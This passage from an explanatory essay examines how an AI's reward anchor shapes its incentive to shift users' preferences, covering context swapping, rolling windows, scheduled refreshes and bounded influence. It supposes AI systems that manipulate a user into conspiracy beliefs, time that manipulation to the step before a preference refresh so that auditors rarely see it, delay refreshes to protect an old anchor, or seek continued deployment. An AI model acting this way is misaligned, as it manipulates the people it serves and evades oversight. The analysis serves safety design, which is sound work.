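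The experimenters tested each explanation with an algorithm to which only that explanation could apply. When the outer loop was a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval, learners failed only if T was above 1. To isolate the correlation, the experimenters used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, with no outer loop and no weight on the future. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but the experimenters had fixed the starting state and given it one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect. This is good evidence that a supposedly short-sighted learner can fail, but weak evidence about how often one would.

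### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment for each learner and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its copy, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

Bob's case shows why this can work. Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant over two sessions and keeps whichever scores higher. Version A maximises each session's score without preparing for the next one. Version B does the same, except that it influences a natural Bob on the last step.

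| | Version A | Version B | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version keeps its own Bob | 100 + 100 = 200 | −10 + 1,000 = 990 | B |
| The versions swap Bobs after session 1 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | −10 − 10 = −20 | A |

After the swap, Version A gets the Bob whom Version B gave up points to influence. The company now keeps Version A, which does not prepare Bob for later sessions. But Version A gets its 1,000 points by showing this Bob conspiracy theories throughout the second session. Swapping changes which version the company keeps, but it does not help a person whom another version has already influenced.

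In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, where cooperation still reached 20%. In the Q-learning experiments, no run with swapping ended up cooperating most of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news recommender, a setting much closer to the cases that matter for anchoring. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often if the top article interested them, and seeing an article on a topic always raised their interest in that topic. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, using 20 learners, intervals of ten steps and 20 trials.

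Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests both faster and more in total. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the revealed incentive. If they are right, a test on a weak model could miss the problem.

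Context swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far the users shifted. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this environment because the copies become different over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Real users differ from one another at least as much as the copies do. Krueger and colleagues also call the simulation extremely crude. It was designed so that users would change, and the main results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

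Swapping is also harder to use on a deployed assistant. It works by making separate learners compete, so that one bears the loss and another gets the benefit. If all users talk to copies of a single model and the developer trains that model on each user's long-run satisfaction, moving users between copies changes nothing, because the same model bears the loss and gets the benefit. Swapping could still be useful when a company tests several versions, if it reassigned users at every session rather than leaving each user with one version for a month.

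Hiding an incentive also doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer that an AI have no incentive either way, since one that works to preserve preferences would also resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The episode scheme avoids this resistance between sessions, but it can still produce lock-in within a session, as it does for influenced Bob.

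### Language-model agents that learn across episodes

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop extended optimization beyond the learners' horizon as a side effect. Some recent methods for training language-model agents deliberately reward the agent for results in later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which groups several episodes into one trial and trains the agent on discounted reward across all of them. This gives the agent a reason to explore in the early episodes and use what it finds in the later ones. Between episodes the agent writes a reflection, and training rewards the reflection based on the result of the next episode.

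*MAGE* (2026) adapts this approach and gives each action credit for the rest of its own episode and for later ones. It also scores an episode by its improvement on the one before. Applied to Bob, that rule would make shifting him even more attractive. Leaving him alone for two sessions scores 100 and then 0, for a total of 100. Influencing him at the end of the first scores −10 and then 1,010, for a total of 1,000. The low first score comes back as improvement in the second session, so the AI no longer bears the cost of shifting him. (This adds the improvements without discounting, whereas *MAGE* allows for discounting later episodes.)

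Rewarding an agent across episodes is much less of a problem if the world resets between them. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), each new episode restarts the environment under the same rules, and the agent keeps a transcript of the earlier episodes. It can learn about the task without being able to change it for later episodes. A person does not reset between sessions, so the same training method, applied to repeated sessions with one user, would also reward the agent for having changed that user. None of these three works tests whether agents change users in this way.

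*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains agents to keep notes in files that last for one episode, so that they can reuse information that no longer fits in the model's active context. The agent's reward still ends with the episode. An assistant that keeps notes on a user for months could use them to continue a slow campaign of persuasion, but memory alone gives it no reason to start one.

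Some evidence even suggests that longer memory makes agents look ahead less. *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* reports tests of seven language models in four social dilemma games over 500 rounds. Giving the models more of the game history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. An analysis of 378,000 reasoning traces linked the decline to less reasoning about future payoffs. Extra training on forward-looking reasoning reduced the effect and carried over to new games, so how far ahead an agent looks seems to depend more on its training than on its memory.

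An AI might also pursue effects beyond the episode even if its reward doesn't extend that far. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that seeks high reward in the current episode from one that wants to be deployed, whatever its reward. The reward-seeker would leave natural Bob alone. An AI that wanted to stay in use might accept a worse session now if it expected Bob to become a more loyal user. This argument is about which motives training could produce, and it doesn't show that any current assistant has such a motive.

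### Small shifts that add up

Even if training rewards nothing beyond the session, a person can change a great deal over many sessions. Suppose someone's taste for sensational news starts at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each session, the AI scores slightly better by showing stories a little more sensational than the person preferred at the start of that session, and this raises their taste by 0.01. After 50 sessions their taste is at 0.70, a total shift of 0.50. But the anchor for the fiftieth session is 0.69, so the shift measured in that session is only 0.01.

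In this example, the AI shifts the person's taste as a side effect of doing well in the current session, without ever preparing for a later one. Each new anchor is then set to the taste left by the last session, as if it were the person's own preference. With the deployment anchor, the stories would still have been compared with a taste of 0.20. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, recommenders with ordinary training also shifted their users, even without an outer loop to reveal an incentive to do so.

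The shifts must mostly go in the same direction to matter this much. If each were equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance after 50 sessions would be about 0.07. The shifts could plausibly keep going in one direction if the same kind of content scores a little better every time.

Any single shift would be hard to notice. Suppose a safety team raises an alarm whenever a session moves a user by more than 0.05. Each session moves the user by only 0.01, so none of the 50 triggers the alarm. If the team instead compares the end of each session with the first anchor, the alarm sounds after the sixth. Measurement error makes single shifts even harder to detect. If each reading has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 0.14, which is fourteen times the shift in one session but less than a third of the shift over all 50.

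A developer could therefore keep the first anchor as a check while scoring the AI against the newest one. Krueger and colleagues measured change this way, comparing users' current interests with their initial ones. But a total shift of 0.50 does not show how much the AI contributed, since the person might have shifted that much without it.

### How long an episode should be

Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon affects an AI's incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an AI that plans over five steps cannot carry out a persuasion strategy that takes twenty. It can also make influence more worthwhile, by leaving more time to make up for an initial loss. And it can expose the AI to long-term downsides of influence that a shorter horizon would hide. The first two effects favor short episodes, and the third favors long ones.

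The second effect works differently under the episode anchor than under real-time scoring. Shifting natural Bob never gives the AI a net gain within a session, however long the session lasts. But if some outer loop rewards later sessions, longer ones make the shift more valuable, because the AI gains 90 points for every step of the next session. It gains 180 points if that session has two steps and 4,500 if it has fifty, for the same initial loss of 110.

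Carroll and colleagues illustrate the hidden costs with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged later. An AI with a horizon of one step shows clickbait because its sum ends before the loss occurs. So the boundary removes the AI's reason to avoid spoiling the next session, along with its reason to prepare Bob for it.

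Some invented numbers show how this depends on the anchor. Say that a normal user scores ordinary news at 10 and clickbait at 15, and that clickbait leaves them disillusioned for the rest of the session. A disillusioned user scores news at 2 and clickbait at 0. Over a session of five steps:

| What the AI shows | Real-time score | Score by the session's first anchor |
|---|---|---|
| News throughout | 50 | 50 |
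| News for four steps, then clickbait | 55 | 55 |
| Clickbait throughout | 15 | 75 |

With real-time scoring, the longer session nearly solves the problem. The AI shows news until the final step and then clickbait, because the disappointment no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their version. They add that an AI that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it would show news throughout if that number is greater than one.

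Extending the session does not help under the episode anchor. The user's initial liking for clickbait is the standard for every step, so the AI does best to show clickbait every time. The user's later disillusionment does not count until the next session, when their new preferences become the anchor and the AI switches to news. A shorter session would let the AI learn of the disappointment sooner, though it would still show clickbait at the start.

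YouTube looked into longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction, that a short horizon rules out. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether real recommenders find such strategies.

There is also no simple rule that influence becomes safer or riskier as the horizon grows. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed for real-time scoring, influence greatly reduces reward at first, then brings a high reward, and then brings less at each later step. It is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, while shortening it to 5 would not.

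In many products, users also help decide how long an episode lasts. If each conversation counts as an episode, an AI in a chat that has stayed open for a year is still held to the user's preferences from a year ago. A user who starts a new chat for every question sets a new anchor each time.

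## Rolling windows

A rolling window keeps the anchor at a constant age, so it doesn't matter when a user happens to open a new chat. One version scores each step by the preferences the person held w steps earlier. Another uses an average over the last several steps. Both anchors move forward all the time, and the cases below assume an AI that goes on counting its rewards as they move. (All the sums about Bob under a window are additions to the published example.)

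### Scoring by the preferences of w steps ago

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the lag is five steps. If the AI influences him at step 0, natural Bob scores that at −100, 110 less than inaction. Bob is a believer at step 1, but the AI gains nothing from this until step 6, when his state of mind at step 1 becomes the anchor. Showing him a conspiracy theory at step 6 then scores +100, 90 more than the AI would have received at that step if it had left him alone throughout. It also makes him a believer at step 7, and his preferences at that step will be used to score step 12.

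So the AI pays 110 once and gets 90 back every w + 1 steps, as long as it repeats the influence each time. One return doesn't cover the cost, but two do. The horizon therefore has to include steps 0, w + 1 and 2(w + 1), and influence pays only if

$$H \ge 2w + 3$$

This gives three steps with no lag, as under real-time scoring, and 13 with a lag of five. At exactly 13 steps, the AI scores highest by influencing Bob only at steps 0, 6 and 12, for a total of 200, compared with 130 for inaction. From 18 steps onward, it influences him every time.

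The lag raises the initial loss from turning Bob into a full-time believer to 110(w + 1) points, but it doesn't change the 90 points that the AI gains at every step afterwards. Over a long enough horizon, those gains always make up for the loss. With a lag of 30 days and an AI that plans a year ahead, constant influence loses 100 points a day for 31 days and then gains 100 a day for 334, for a total of 30,300, compared with 3,650 for leaving Bob alone. To deter this AI, the lag would have to be at least 182 days, about half its planning horizon.

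A designer has an easier time with an AI that discounts later rewards. If each step's reward counts for γ times the one before, the returns from one chain of influence exceed its cost only if

$$\gamma^{\,w+1} > 0.55$$

With γ = 0.99, a lag of 59 steps is enough however long the AI runs. But choosing the lag this way requires knowing how far ahead the AI actually looks, and retraining on a long-run metric can extend that distance even if γ stays the same.

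### Scoring by an average

Now let the anchor be the average of Bob's last n states of mind, including the current one, and let f be the share of them in which he was influenced. The AI's score for a step is then

- influence: −100(1 − f) + 100f = 200f − 100
- inaction: 10(1 − f) − 100f = 10 − 110f

Influence scores higher once f exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. Below that share, the AI must accept a lower score now to fill the window with influenced readings.

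With a window of ten natural readings, constant influence scores −100, −80, −60 and so on, reaching +100 at the eleventh step. After six steps the AI is 360 points behind where inaction would have put it. It overtakes inaction at the thirteenth step, with 200 points against 130. Stopping and starting only makes the window fill more slowly, so the best policy is either to leave Bob alone or to influence him throughout. In general, influence pays if

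$$H > \frac{10(n+1)}{9}$$

An average is therefore weaker than a lag that reaches equally far back. A lag of five steps deters any AI with a horizon of up to 12, while an average of the six readings over that span deters only those with a horizon of up to 7.

The average also has a tipping point at four influenced readings out of ten, when another conspiracy theory scores −20 and inaction scores −34. Even an AI that looks only one step ahead then chooses to continue, so shortening its horizon at this stage would not help Bob. This is true whether this AI produced the four readings or Bob picked them up somewhere else.

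Below the tipping point, an average has an advantage over a lag. Suppose a friend talks Bob into believing something for one step. Under a lag, that reading becomes the anchor w steps later, and even a short-sighted AI then influences him, which produces another influenced reading. This repeats every w + 1 steps for as long as the AI runs. In an average over three or more readings, the others outweigh the influenced one, which then drops out of the window. Given how often people in the kidney survey answered the same question differently, this advantage matters for ordinary noise as well as for influence.

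The threshold is 35% because influenced Bob has the stronger preference. His scores for the two actions differ by 200 and natural Bob's by only 110, so a minority of influenced readings is enough to outweigh the rest. A designer could rescale the scores to make the two differences equal, which would raise the threshold to half the window. But this assumes that the two Bobs care equally, and nothing in the model supports that assumption any better than it supports the original numbers.

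Many systems use weights that fade with age instead of a window with a fixed cutoff. Suppose the current reading gets a weight of 0.1 and each earlier reading gets 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. Natural Bob's preferences then never disappear completely from the anchor, but five consecutive acts of influence still take the influenced share past 35%, and the AI still gains by influencing Bob over any horizon of 20 steps or more.

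### What the delay costs

Suppose a person's taste changes by 0.01 per step for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. An anchor is then out of date in proportion to the average age of the readings in it:

| Anchor | How far behind the person's current taste | Shortest horizon at which influencing Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 15 steps | 0.15 | 33 |
| Average of the last 31 readings | 0.15 | 36 |
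| Lag of 30 steps | 0.30 | 63 |

For a given amount of staleness, the two designs offer almost the same protection. Doubling the lag roughly doubles both the staleness and the protection. A window makes it harder for the AI to shift Bob's preferences and delays the benefit of doing so, but a patient AI still has an incentive to shift them, and everyone whose preferences change honestly has to wait longer for the AI to act on the new ones.

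The designs differ more when preferences change suddenly. Suppose Bob comes to like conspiracy theories on his own and the AI has no effect on him. With a lag of ten steps, the AI acts on his old preferences for ten steps after the change. With an average over ten readings, it does so for only three. If he later changes back, the AI using the average takes six steps to follow, because his feelings were stronger when he liked conspiracy theories, and they outweigh the rest until readings from that period make up less than 35% of the window.

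Neither design helps Bob if he is already a believer when he arrives and every reading in the window was taken while he was one. The AI keeps him influenced, as it does under the deployment anchor, so each new reading that enters the window matches the old ones.

### Systems that discard old preferences

Engineers mostly use windows to improve accuracy rather than to protect people from influence. *ODIN* (2025), which describes a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries, gives the example of a user who first uses "total sales" to mean gross sales and later uses it to mean final sales. It lists a sliding window of recent feedback and a gradual decay of older preferences as common remedies.

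Both remedies discard information that is still valid. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) point out in *PEARL* that a user who switches from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Their method chooses among responses from several language models and receives the user's rating only for the one it chose. It tracks its confidence about each combination of features. When its error in predicting a rating exceeds its recent average error for that user, it lowers its confidence in the features involved and leaves the rest unchanged.

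The selective method was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models, with some users' preferences artificially changed. It beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated scored 0.480, below the 0.537 from choosing at random, so using an outdated anchor can be worse than using none. When preferences stayed stable, the selective method did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

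This suggests that a designer need not use the same w for every preference. Alice's taste in food could have a short window and her wish for privacy a long one. But Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy judge success by the user's current ratings, which is real-time scoring. If an AI turned Bob into a believer, his new ratings would differ from the method's predictions, and the method would quickly lose confidence in its earlier estimates of natural Bob's preferences, just as it would after an honest change.

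Even a system with no deliberate lag has some delay. In *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of product reviews, a simulated user's interest moves steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions of the system adapted late because feedback arrives only after each summary, but the version that added randomness to its choice of evidence recovered better. A system that keeps showing content that matches its current estimate of the user's interests gets little feedback about anything else, so that estimate can persist even when the window would allow a new one.

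### Updating after a correction

Instead of using a fixed delay, an AI can keep the stored preferences until the person objects. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called PAHF that keeps written notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks before acting. If it acts wrongly, the user corrects it, and the agent revises the relevant note or adds one.

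The experiment had four phases. Agents learned the preferences of simulated users, then took a test without feedback. The experimenters next replaced each user's profile with a changed one (someone whose favourite drink was Coke might now prefer Sprite), let the agents learn again, and gave a second test. There were 40 users in a household setting, where the agent fetched and placed objects, and 20 in an online shop, where it chose among three products or bought nothing. These were the percentages of tasks that the agents got right:

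| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shop, before change | Shop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks first, no corrections | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's running text gives 67.9 and 70.5 as results after the change, but its table has them before it.)

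The two tests evidently differed in difficulty, since even the household agent with no memory improved by 12 points, so it is safer to compare agents on the same test. After the change, the household agent that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory, because its notes made the preferences seem clear and it stopped asking. The agents that accepted corrections did much better in both settings. In the household setting, also asking questions beforehand made no clear difference after the change.

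Liang and colleagues also show why corrections help. If a user's preferences change K times, requests are otherwise unambiguous, and the agent updates after its first mistake following each change, it makes about K mistakes, however long it runs. An agent that lags ten steps behind could make ten mistakes per change.

But updating on the first correction has the same weakness against influence as a very short window. An AI that changed Bob would only have to wait for his first complaint as a believer before it could score well by his new preferences. It would also have some control over the timing, because its actions determine when he has something to complain about. The experiment could not show whether an agent would exploit this, because the simulated users' preferences followed a script that the agent could not affect.

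### When the human is the manipulator

Some evidence suggests that slow learning can deter manipulation, but it comes from a setting with the roles reversed. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a person who tries to deceive a regulator. The regulator pays people to choose greener options, such as cycling, and pays reluctant people more. A keen cyclist might therefore pretend to prefer driving.

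If the regulator believes whatever profile people declare, a cyclist can claim to be a driver, collect the higher payment and keep cycling. But if the regulator infers profiles from past choices, the cyclist has to leave her bicycle at home often enough to look like a driver. Araldo and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of manipulation. In simulations based on travel choices in London, with payments of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three types of traveller, this cost exceeded the gain from pretending. Travellers did benefit from pretending when the regulator accepted declarations immediately.

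They also prove a limit on how much pretending can gain. Let C be its smallest possible cost per interaction, R the difference to the pretender between receiving the highest and the lowest payment, and D a measure of how much one choice can reveal about which of the two profiles a person has. Pretending is certain not to pay at interaction t if

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

For example, if C is half of R and D is 0.02, the guarantee lasts through the 25th interaction. If C is a quarter of R, it lasts through the seventh. Slow inference, like a lag, therefore gives protection for a limited time. After that, manipulation may still not be worthwhile, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

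The comparison with Bob is less reassuring in other respects. The cyclist still wants to cycle, so she is worse off for as long as she pretends, whereas an AI that changes Bob scores worse only until the anchor catches up, and then scores better than before. Araldo and colleagues also assume that the manipulator keeps to one false profile, because people are not capable of elaborate long-range planning. A patient AI under a rolling window is dangerous because it may be capable of such planning.

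### A limit on how fast preferences may change

A rolling window makes it less rewarding for an AI to influence a person's preferences, but a designer could instead forbid influence beyond a set limit. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they call bounded influence, limits both how far and how quickly a system may shift those preferences. They have in mind cases like a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment by showing ever shorter and more stimulating clips, which leaves people less able to enjoy anything long. The AI may still pursue a high score, but only with policies that stay within the limits, however large the future reward for exceeding them.

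The proposal compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. The gap at each step may not exceed a cap, δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over all steps may not exceed a budget, B. The cap limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. It is therefore the better safeguard against small shifts that add up over many sessions, which a true speed limit would miss.

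The budget counts a shift again at every step it lasts. Suppose an AI tutor gives a pupil a lasting interest in history, which counts as a gap of 0.05 from the baseline, and the budget B is 1. The budget runs out after 20 steps even if the tutor does nothing more to change the pupil. To stay within it for longer, the tutor would have to avoid creating the interest or wear it down afterwards. A limit meant to prevent manipulation could therefore lock people into their baseline preferences.

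Because the formula compares expected preferences, it also permits a limited chance of full influence. If natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, with inaction as the baseline, a cap of 0.3 rules out influencing him with certainty but allows the AI to do it with a probability of 30% at each step. Across many users like Bob, about three in ten could be believers at any time, each completely converted, until the budget ran out. A designer could prevent this by applying the cap to each person's actual preferences, if anyone could measure them well enough. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open, and report no experiments.

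## Asking again on a schedule

A designer can also hold the AI to a person's preferences for a set number of steps, K, and then ask for them again. A company that retrains its chatbot on new user feedback every few months roughly does this. The anchor is never more than K − 1 steps old, which limits the worst failures of the deployment anchor. With K = 10, Derek, the unhappy poet, could object at step 10, after nine bad steps and a loss of 90 points by his own scores.

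Unlike an AI whose episodes are separate, this one keeps adding up its reward after each refresh, so it has a stake in the person's next answer. The simplest case is an AI that does nothing about this. (The interval formula and the sums about Bob are additions to the published example.)

### How often to ask an honest question

Suppose that each round of questions costs the person c points in time and annoyance, and that every step costs d points for each step of the anchor's age. Over a period of K steps, the average cost per step is

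$$\frac{c}{K} + \frac{d(K-1)}{2}$$

Asking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest at

$$K^* = \sqrt{2c/d}$$

With c = 20 and d = 0.1, the best interval is 20 steps, which gives an average loss of 1.95 points per step. Asking every 10 steps or every 40 raises the loss to 2.45, about a quarter more. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the drift rate, so someone whose preferences drift four times as fast needs to be asked only twice as often.

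The formula assumes that every answer is correct and that someone can estimate d. Two studies give an idea of how far these assumptions hold.

### What people say when asked again

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had described in 2023, in a few sentences, how they wanted AI systems to behave. About 22 months later, the researchers showed them their own statements, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Agreement was this high even though participants' use of language models had grown a great deal. Over the same period, the share who used them every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

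At least 92% of participants agreed with their old statements, but 46.8% edited them when Kirk and colleagues offered the chance. So at least 38.8% agreed with their statement and changed it anyway. Most of the edits were small. When the researchers sorted the preferences by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

These figures can give a rough interval. If 8% of statements stop being true in 22 months, about 0.36% do so each month. If a wrong statement does its owner 100 points of harm a month and the burden of asking is still 20 points (both invented numbers), then d is 0.36 and the best interval is about ten and a half months. If every edit counts as a wrong statement, the interval drops to a little over four months. The longer interval is probably more accurate for this kind of statement, since few of the edits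 changed much. It could also be too long, because people may agree with their own old words out of habit, and because only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again.

In the kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, participants often changed their answers within two weeks. The researchers did not show them their earlier answers and shuffled the layout each time so that participants would not recognise the question. The repeated pairs ranged from the easiest, where seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same person, to the hardest, where four favoured each. Participants changed their answers more often on pairs that were close calls by their own standards, as estimated from their other choices. Those who took longer to decide were also somewhat less consistent. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the person finds the question hard.

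Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants by the steadiness of their answers and of the decision rules fitted to those answers. On both measures, 147 people were steadier than the median and 153 were less steady. The steady group came to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and wanted to finish, in which case a designer should keep their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

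The unsteady group kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Models trained on an individual's choices made more errors for this group than for the steady group, by 16 percentage points in one comparison. These were also the people whose models lost accuracy over time, so the best interval for asking again differs between people. Those who need to be asked most often also give the least reliable answers.

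A designer can reduce the noise by asking the same question more than once. Suppose that 5% of the time, someone gives an answer they would normally reject. Two of their answers will differ 9.5% of the time even if their preferences never change. If the designer takes the majority of three independent answers, the chance of storing the wrong answer falls from 5% to 0.7%.

General statements may last for years and particular choices for days, but the studies also asked in different ways, which could explain some of the difference. Kirk and colleagues displayed the old answer and invited people to keep it, while the kidney survey made people answer from scratch. Displaying the old answer favours the existing anchor, including any mistakes in it, while asking from scratch lets in more noise. A designer could ask from scratch, then show the person any difference between the old and new answers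 and ask which one they meant.

The form of the question affects the answer even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X*, participants talked to four language models, rated each conversation out of 100 and also ranked the models. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. People's behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. If a designer collects ratings at one refresh and rankings at the next, the change of method alone will make some preferences appear to have changed.

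Asking is expensive, and having a language model answer for the person could save money. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Even when it could read the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They used a fairly simple method with an older model, so better simulations may be possible. People also seem not to mind being asked. On average, participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

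### The last step before the refresh

Now suppose the AI does act on its stake in the answer. Bob starts out natural, and the AI adds up its reward over two periods of K steps. Bob's state of mind at step K becomes the second anchor.

The AI's best alternative to leaving him alone throughout is to wait until step K − 1, the last one before the refresh. It shows him a conspiracy theory then and keeps doing so for the whole second period. As with back-to-back sessions, the first exposure costs it 110 points and each of the K steps after the refresh gains it 90, so altogether the AI gains

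$$90K - 110$$

| Steps between refreshes | Never influence Bob | Influence him from the last step before the refresh | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 40 | 110 | 70 |
| 10 | 200 | 990 | 790 |

Starting earlier would waste points. If the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory three steps before the refresh and then stops, he is back to natural by the time anyone asks him. To keep him influenced, it would have to show him another at every step, losing another 110 points each time. So it behaves exactly as natural Bob would like for K − 1 steps and misbehaves on one. With K = 10, an auditor who inspected a single random step of the first period would have a one in ten chance of noticing the misbehavior.

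Longer periods mean fewer refreshes, but the AI gains more by distorting each one. The AI also loses points only once, just before the first refresh. In the second period, influenced Bob's preferences determine the score, so exposing him just before the next refresh earns +100 and ensures that he is still influenced when he is asked again. If the AI starts exposing Bob just before the first refresh and never stops, it gains 90(H − K) − 110 points over any horizon H that extends past that refresh. For a horizon of 60 steps, that is 5,110 points with K = 2, 4,390 with K = 10 and 2,590 with K = 30. Lengthening the period reduces this gain only by postponing the first refresh.

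By this measure, a schedule protects Bob as well as a fixed lag does. Influencing him becomes worthwhile only when the horizon H extends at least two steps past the first refresh at step K, so H must be at least K + 2. With K = 31, the anchor is 15 steps old on average and the threshold is 33 steps, the same as for a constant lag of 15 steps.

The match disappears if the AI looks a fixed distance ahead and makes a new plan at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of horizon planning depth and distinguish it from one that ends with the episode. An AI that looks only three steps ahead leaves Bob alone for most of the period, because the refresh is too far away to matter. On the last step before the refresh, it compares 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 with −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and influences him. It would do this even if K were a thousand, because a scheduled refresh gets closer with each step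 until the payoff falls within even a short horizon. With a lag of 15 steps, the payoff is always the same distance away, so an AI has to look 33 steps ahead to find influence worthwhile.

This undermines the formula for the best interval. With K = 20, the AI gains 1,690 points by distorting the answer. By natural Bob's scores, the false anchor then loses him 110 points at every step it lasts, whichever interval the designer chose. The 1.95 points per step that the formula is meant to minimise hardly matter in comparison.

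A modified formula still makes sense in one case, when someone always catches the false answer and restores the old anchor, but the AI hasn't learned this and tries again before each refresh. Bob then suffers only the exposure itself, which adds 110 points to the loss from asking. The best interval becomes √(2 × 130/0.1), or about 51 steps instead of 20.

### Protecting the old answer

An AI can also have the opposite motive if it knows the anchor will change but still judges everything, including what happens after the refresh, by the old anchor.

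Suppose a friend turns Bob into a lasting believer while the anchor is still natural Bob. At the refresh, Bob will ask for conspiracy theories, and the AI will have to show them to him for K steps. Each of those steps loses 110 points by natural Bob's preferences. With K = 10, an AI loyal to natural Bob would give up anything less than 1,100 points to prevent this. It could try to talk Bob out of his new beliefs before the refresh, or delay the question, for example by sending the reminder when he is busy. Each step of delay would avoid a loss of 110 points. If the old anchor is influenced Bob and the new answer would come from natural Bob, the loss is 200 points per step.

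An AI that plans as if the current anchor will last forever has neither motive. Carroll and colleagues describe a version that plans again at every step using the person's latest preferences, which they note is essentially the same as an earlier procedure by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Such an AI would encourage Derek to become a poet but stop once he was unhappy, which improves on the permanent anchor. It could still change people as a side effect. It would also have to remain ignorant of refreshes, which is hard to guarantee if the developer chooses between versions of the AI by their results over several periods.

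### Elections as refreshes with a known date

Governments that face elections on known dates provide some evidence about asking on a schedule. A vote on one day decides who holds power for years, so an incumbent has a reason to look good around that day. Economists use the term *political budget cycle* for a rise in spending or borrowing, or a cut in taxes, around an election.

*The political budget cycles in emerging and developing countries* covers 91 countries from 1992 to 2019. Government spending rose in election years and even more in the year before, then fell in the year after. One explanation in the paper is that governments start early because spending takes time to have an effect. Influence works on Bob immediately, so the last step is the best time for the AI to start. If its influence took longer to work, it would have to start sooner.

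The effect varies a lot. In Latin America between 1990 and 2006, the primary balance (government revenue minus all spending except interest) worsened by close to 0.7% of GDP in election years, while in OECD countries it barely moved. The effect can also last. In data on up to 104 emerging and developing economies from 1993 to 2022, described on the economics site VoxEU, deficits and public-sector wage bills rose around elections and stayed up afterwards.

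Some economists doubt that there is much of a cycle. Mandon and Cazals (2019) combined 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation, although this bias had shrunk over 25 years. An earlier draft, *Political Budget Cycles*, used more regressions and concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but that scholars considerably exaggerate how much. A pooled analysis of 1,198 estimates from 88 studies found a small effect that remained after a correction for publication bias.

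Known election dates seem to tempt some governments to time their budgets around them, but the average effect is small and depends heavily on the country. This supports the worry about Bob less than the arithmetic might suggest. However, governments have opponents and journalists watching for this behaviour, and an AI talking to one user in private may have neither. The comparison is also limited because a government that raises pensions before an election mostly changes what voters have, and may not change what they value. The budget figures are therefore evidence about timing, but they provide little evidence of how easily anyone can change a person's preferences.

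### Hiding the date

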